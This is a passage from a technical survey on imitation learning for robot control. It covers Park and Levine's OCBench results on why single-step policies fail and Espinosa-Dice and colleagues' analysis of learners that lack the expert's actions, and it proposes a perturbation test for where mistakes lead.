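Tasks that involve handling objects often violate both of the main requirements of the RBAS assumption. Several actions may be acceptable. For example, a person can grasp a block from either side. Many errors are also reversible, and a person who drops the block can usually pick it up again.

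Park and Levine built OCBench (October 2026), a benchmark for studying imitation of such demonstrations in simulation. A script performs each of its 28 tasks in a way that resembles a human demonstrator. For every episode, the script draws random points for phases such as grasping, lifting and carrying, and connects them with smooth curves. It also varies the grasping angle, speed and overall strategy. Because the script follows its plan for the whole movement, its actions are consistent over time and its trajectories don't have the random jitter of many earlier scripts. Occasionally it makes a mistake and recovers.

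Policies that chose one action at a time from the current state almost completely failed on two tasks, one with a block and one from a group called hanoi. A shortage of demonstrations cannot explain the failure, because the simulator can produce up to 200,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, which lets a learner train on a continuous stream of new demonstrations. Policies that executed 25 actions at a time, or half a second of movement, did much better.

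Park and Levine tested two explanations. The first is that single-step policies make more decisions and so accumulate more errors. If that were the only cause, a policy that chose each action from a state randomly delayed by up to nine steps should also have failed, but it performed well, though not as well as one that executed 25 actions at a time. The second is that the script's plan can't be inferred from the current state. When the script drew a new plan at every step, the difference between the two kinds of policy shrank but didn't disappear, so both causes may contribute.

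A hidden plan would do no harm in a finite MDP if the learner could fit the demonstrations exactly. Suppose the learner takes each action as often as the demonstrator does in the same state at the same step. Its state-action distribution then matches the demonstrator's at step 1, so its state distribution matches at step 2, and so on. The learner may combine parts of different plans, but it earns the same expected reward. Single-step policies therefore probably fail partly because small errors in the fit take the robot outside the narrow range of states in the demonstrations.

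Another experiment by Park and Levine supports this. They changed only the relative scale of the inputs, for example by making position coordinates ten times larger. The resulting policies fitted the demonstrations almost equally well but differed greatly in how often they completed the task. They also behaved differently in the states the robot reached on its own.

At least some mistakes on these tasks are reversible, because the script recovers from its own. Its demonstrations include the states that follow those mistakes, so those states are in the expert-reachable set. A learner therefore can't identify a mistake merely because it leads to one of them. The experiments show that single-step policies reach states they don't recover from, but not whether recovery was impossible or the policy failed to find a way to recover.

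Park and Levine acknowledge that scripts don't imitate people perfectly. The results are evidence about one kind of structure in human data. They come from simulated tasks, and most experiments had only two training runs.

### Actions the learner does not have

So far, the learner has been able to take the expert's action once it knows what that action is. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot do this. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to, and a humanoid robot's body differs from that of the person it imitates. Even two robots of the same model can differ because of wear.

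Such a learner can go wrong by seeking expert-like states. Suppose an expert crosses a narrow ledge without difficulty, while the learner's best available step keeps it on the ledge with probability 0.9. There is also a safe path that the expert never uses. Only the ledge leads to recorded states, so the learner chooses it under the scoring rule. After 20 steps, the learner is still on the ledge with probability 0.12.

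Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. Let Π be the set of policies the learner can carry out and ρ_E the distribution of states the expert visits. The advantage A_r^π(s,a) is the expected gain, under reward function r, from taking action a in state s and then following π, compared with following π from the start. For a current policy π and reward r, the completeness error is

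E_{s∼ρ_E}[max_a A_r^π(s,a)] − max_{π'∈Π} E_{s∼ρ_E, a∼π'(·|s)}[A_r^π(s,a)].

The first term is the average gain if the learner could choose any action in each state. The second is the best average gain a policy in Π can achieve. The reward-agnostic error ε_Π is the largest difference between the two over all policies in Π and all reward functions under consideration. The learner therefore doesn't need to copy the expert's action if another available action is nearly as valuable.

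Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between two steps. It finds a reward function that distinguishes the expert from the learner, then improves the policy by practising from selected states instead of always starting a new episode. With unlimited expert data and practice that starts from the expert's states, its gap is at most

Hε_Π + H²ε_opt + H√(ln|ℛ|/n),

where ε_opt is the error in policy optimisation, ℛ the set of possible reward functions and n the number of rounds. More practice and more rounds reduce the last two terms, but not the first.

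For example, suppose the learner lacks the best action at one of 100 steps, and its best substitute is worth 20 points less. This contributes 20/100 = 0.2 to the completeness error, and the first term allows a loss of 20 points. If each step earns at most one point, the gap can't exceed H, so the bound is informative only if ε_Π is below 1.

The condition restricts what the learner can do in states the expert visits, but not where wrong actions lead. Efficient practice requires some condition of this kind. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a 2024 lower bound by Jia and colleagues for MDPs with H steps and about 2^H states. For any C up to 2^H, there is a set of C policies in which finding a nearly optimal one can take on the order of C queries, even if the expert reveals the value of any action. With 30 steps, C can be about a billion.

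Knowing the transitions reduces the number of demonstrations needed but not necessarily the computation. Another method in the paper, STILE, can find a policy whose distribution is close to the best match available in Π by comparing every pair of policies. That comparison is impossible when the policies are large neural networks.

Practising from expert states can also waste effort if the learner can't reach those states by itself. A robot that practises dunking from a position near the basketball rim learns little of use if it can't jump that high, but it might be able to make a lay-up. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting states from recordings of policies that the learner can carry out. In their experiments on control and walking tasks, this helped more when those recordings covered the states the learner's best available policy would visit.

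### Measuring where mistakes lead

The evidence so far comes mostly from rewards and success rates, which measure transitions only indirectly. A more direct test, proposed here by combining the ideas above, would be to disturb an expert on purpose and count how often the system leaves the states the expert normally visits and how often it returns.

The tester first needs a practical definition of an expert-like state, which could be any state within a certain distance of a recorded one or any state that a classifier like ILID's accepts. The tester then runs the expert again without disturbances and counts how often it leaves the set of expert-like states. This baseline corresponds to u, the probability that the expert's action leads to a state missing from the recordings. Without it, the tester could not tell whether a disturbed run left the set because of the disturbance or because the recordings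 were incomplete.

Next, the tester restarts the simulator from states on new expert trajectories and replaces the expert's action with another. If 20 per cent of steps end outside the region with the expert's action and 50 per cent do with the replacement, the next state gives useful information about which action was right. It gives very little if the second figure is only 22 per cent. This test is a practical version of the earlier requirement that the margin exceed u.

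The test's result can depend on the type of disturbance and how long it lasts. Random actions show how the environment responds in general, while the errors of a trained BC policy show what happens after the mistakes a learner actually makes. OCBench runs at 50 actions per second, so one wrong action lasts 20 milliseconds and may hardly move the arm. The tester should therefore also repeat the wrong action for, say, 10 or 25 steps.

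After each departure, the tester can let the expert continue in one copy of the simulation and the learner in another. If the expert usually returns to the region, the mistake is reversible, and the reward lost along the way helps estimate the recoverability constant μ. If the expert returns and the learner doesn't, the learner hasn't learned how to recover. If neither returns, the task looks more like an RBAS MDP.

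OCBench would be a convenient place to start. Its script can replan from the states a learner reaches, and Park and Levine already use these plans to measure how far the learner's actions differ from the script's. The demonstrations with added noise from Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues show what happens when an expert's actions are disturbed, so they could also supply part of the data.

Such a test can't establish the margin, which is a minimum over all expert-reachable states and wrong actions. Even for a single state and action, ruling out a departure rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 trials without a departure. The tester can more realistically report the average departure rate and how widely it varies. The results also depend on how wide the expert-like region is, so the tester should repeat the analysis with several widths.

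On Hopper, the tester should also switch off the rule that ends an episode after a fall, because it prevents any policy from recovering, even if the robot could have stood up.
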